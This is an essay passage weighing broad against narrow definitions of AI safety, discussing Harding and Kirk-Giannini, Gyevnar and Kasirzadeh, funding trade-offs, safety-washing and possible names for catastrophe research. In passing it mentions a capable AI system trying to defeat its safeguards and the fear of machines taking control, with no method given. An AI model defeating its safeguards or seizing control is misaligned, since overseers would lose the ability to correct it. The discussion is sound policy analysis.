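Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad definition unifies the field better. They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that the methods don't depend on how bad the harm would be. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so a researcher could remove both by filtering that text. A definition that counted only half of this project as safety research would split up work that belongs together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe some catastrophes as larger versions of harms that other researchers already study, such as damage to democracy.

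The seven shared problems support this argument, but people can use the same methods without working in the same field, as biologists and detectives do when they analyse DNA. Some work on catastrophe also has no close equivalent in research on bias or privacy, such as stopping a capable system that understands its safeguards and is trying to defeat them. The broad definition can include that work, but the shared aim of preventing harm is little help in doing it.

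The narrow definition, like the Future of Life Institute's, can separate two similar experiments by their stated purpose, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call gatekeeping. Their own definition also depends on a project's aim. Under it, if one team tests an image classifier to prevent car crashes and another runs the same test to win a competition, only the first is doing AI safety. But this matters less in practice, because a researcher can connect almost any reliability test with some harm. Connecting it with a catastrophe takes a longer argument, and the people who make that argument usually already accept the narrow definition.

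### Would the broad definition reduce more harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two imagined research communities, one that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent and one that automatically puts catastrophe first. They argue that the first should do at least as well as the second, because it can choose any of the same projects and many others. They also expect it to consult more kinds of experts, and think people who understand AI's effects on society may have useful ideas about catastrophe too.

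People who worry about the worst outcomes may object that a broad definition of AI safety would draw attention away from those outcomes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first whenever it prevented the most harm. They suspect that other research would often prevent more.

This answer relies on funders accurately judging how much harm each project would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund can afford only one of two projects. Better hospital software would save 50 lives. Research on a possible disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing 10 million deaths, so on average it would save 1,000 lives. A fund that knew these figures would choose the disaster research. But its reviewers can check the hospital figure and can't check the 1 in 10,000 chance. If they cautiously count the unchecked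 estimate at 1% of its value, they will credit the disaster research with saving only 10 lives and choose the hospital software.

Reserving some money for disaster research would prevent that mistake, but it could cause the opposite one. If the real chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10 million, the research would save one life on average, and the money would have been better spent on the hospital. Which mistake is more likely depends on the probability of catastrophe, and researchers' estimates of it are rough and vary widely. Either way, a fund can reserve money for disaster research without claiming that everything else falls outside AI safety.

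A broad definition of AI safety can also lead people to overestimate how much research aims to prevent catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller found 1,871 safety and ethics papers from 2024 alone, but many were about fairness or noisy data. Krueger's history of the term suggests that this confusion has already happened. A broad definition should therefore come with separate figures for research on catastrophe.

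A related worry is safety-washing, or using talk of safety to make a company look more responsible than it is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that the narrow definition would let developers talk about future disasters while resisting effective regulation. Transformer accuses company leaders of warning about catastrophe and then presenting their own safety research as a reason to build quickly. But the broad definition also allows safety-washing, because a developer could describe ordinary reliability work, which it would have done anyway to please customers, as a large investment in AI safety.

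### What might the focus on extinction cost?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh name three possible drawbacks of treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk:

1. It may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons.
2. It could mislead the public into thinking that safety research is only about existential scenarios.
3. It could create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe the predictions.

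All three are plausible, but their literature review doesn't test any of them. There is some evidence for the first. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. The split between safety and ethics authors is also consistent with exclusion, but differences in training, employers and conferences could produce it too. Interest has grown quickly despite this reputation. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

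To illustrate the third drawback, suppose a government wants AI companies to report serious incidents. A legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction might vote against the rule if its supporters present it only as protection against extinction, but vote for it if they also mention fraud and hospital failures. Other people might ignore the rule if it's presented as a response to software faults, and support it only because they fear something much worse. Surveys or experiments could measure both effects, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't report any.

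Critics also argue that money, talent and attention are limited, so concentrating on a future disaster may leave less for people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It is the dilution worry in reverse, and both assume that the two kinds of research compete for the same resources, which is sometimes false. A donor who cares only about extinction may give nothing to research on hiring software whatever the field is called, but a government with one AI safety budget has to choose between the two.

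Some criticism describes the catastrophic view too narrowly. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says that those who hold this view see existential risk as inherent in AI and separate from how people use it. That description fits the fear of machines taking control but leaves out misuse.

### Would a separate name help?

People who focus on extinction could leave the term "AI safety" to everyone else and call their own work "AI existential safety", as the Future of Life Institute does. This should reduce public confusion. It would also let a privacy researcher say that she works on AI safety without seeming to endorse predictions about extinction.

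Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline, whatever it is called. They argue that a new field with its own conferences, funders and government advisers would lose touch with useful work elsewhere. The complaints about rediscovered interpretability methods suggest that the risk is real. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that in 2022 the researcher Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably in an overview of the field, though he admitted that the first term was vague enough to mean something else.

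These objections are weaker against a subfield than against a separate discipline. Cancer specialists have their own journals and conferences, but they are still doctors and read general medical research when it helps. Work on catastrophe could have a similar place within AI safety. "Existential" is too narrow a name for this work because it excludes disasters that humanity would survive. "Catastrophic AI risk" would fit the research better and make clear which harms it covers, without implying that other harms don't matter.

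### Why good research can't settle the name

The theorems, experiments and accepted papers show that researchers do serious technical work on catastrophe. This removes one objection to the narrow definition but isn't an argument for it. Engineers do excellent research on earthquakes, but building safety also covers loose handrails. If the existence of serious work were enough to define a field, the 110 papers on noise and outliers would equally justify defining AI safety as the study of bad data.

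Counting papers can't refute the narrow definition either. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that the breadth of the papers they found challenges the association of AI safety with existential risk. But they searched for papers using words like "robust", so they were bound to find work on many kinds of harm. Someone who holds the narrow definition could accept every number in the review and reply that most of the 383 papers belong to reliability engineering. That reply would be consistent, but many researchers, including some who worry about catastrophe, use the term "AI safety" more broadly.

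The better arguments are about how a definition affects funding, expert advice and public understanding, but there is little evidence on these effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A company that merged them could compare how many serious problems they caught before and after, and check whether work on the rarest and worst ones suffered. None of these studies makes such a comparison.
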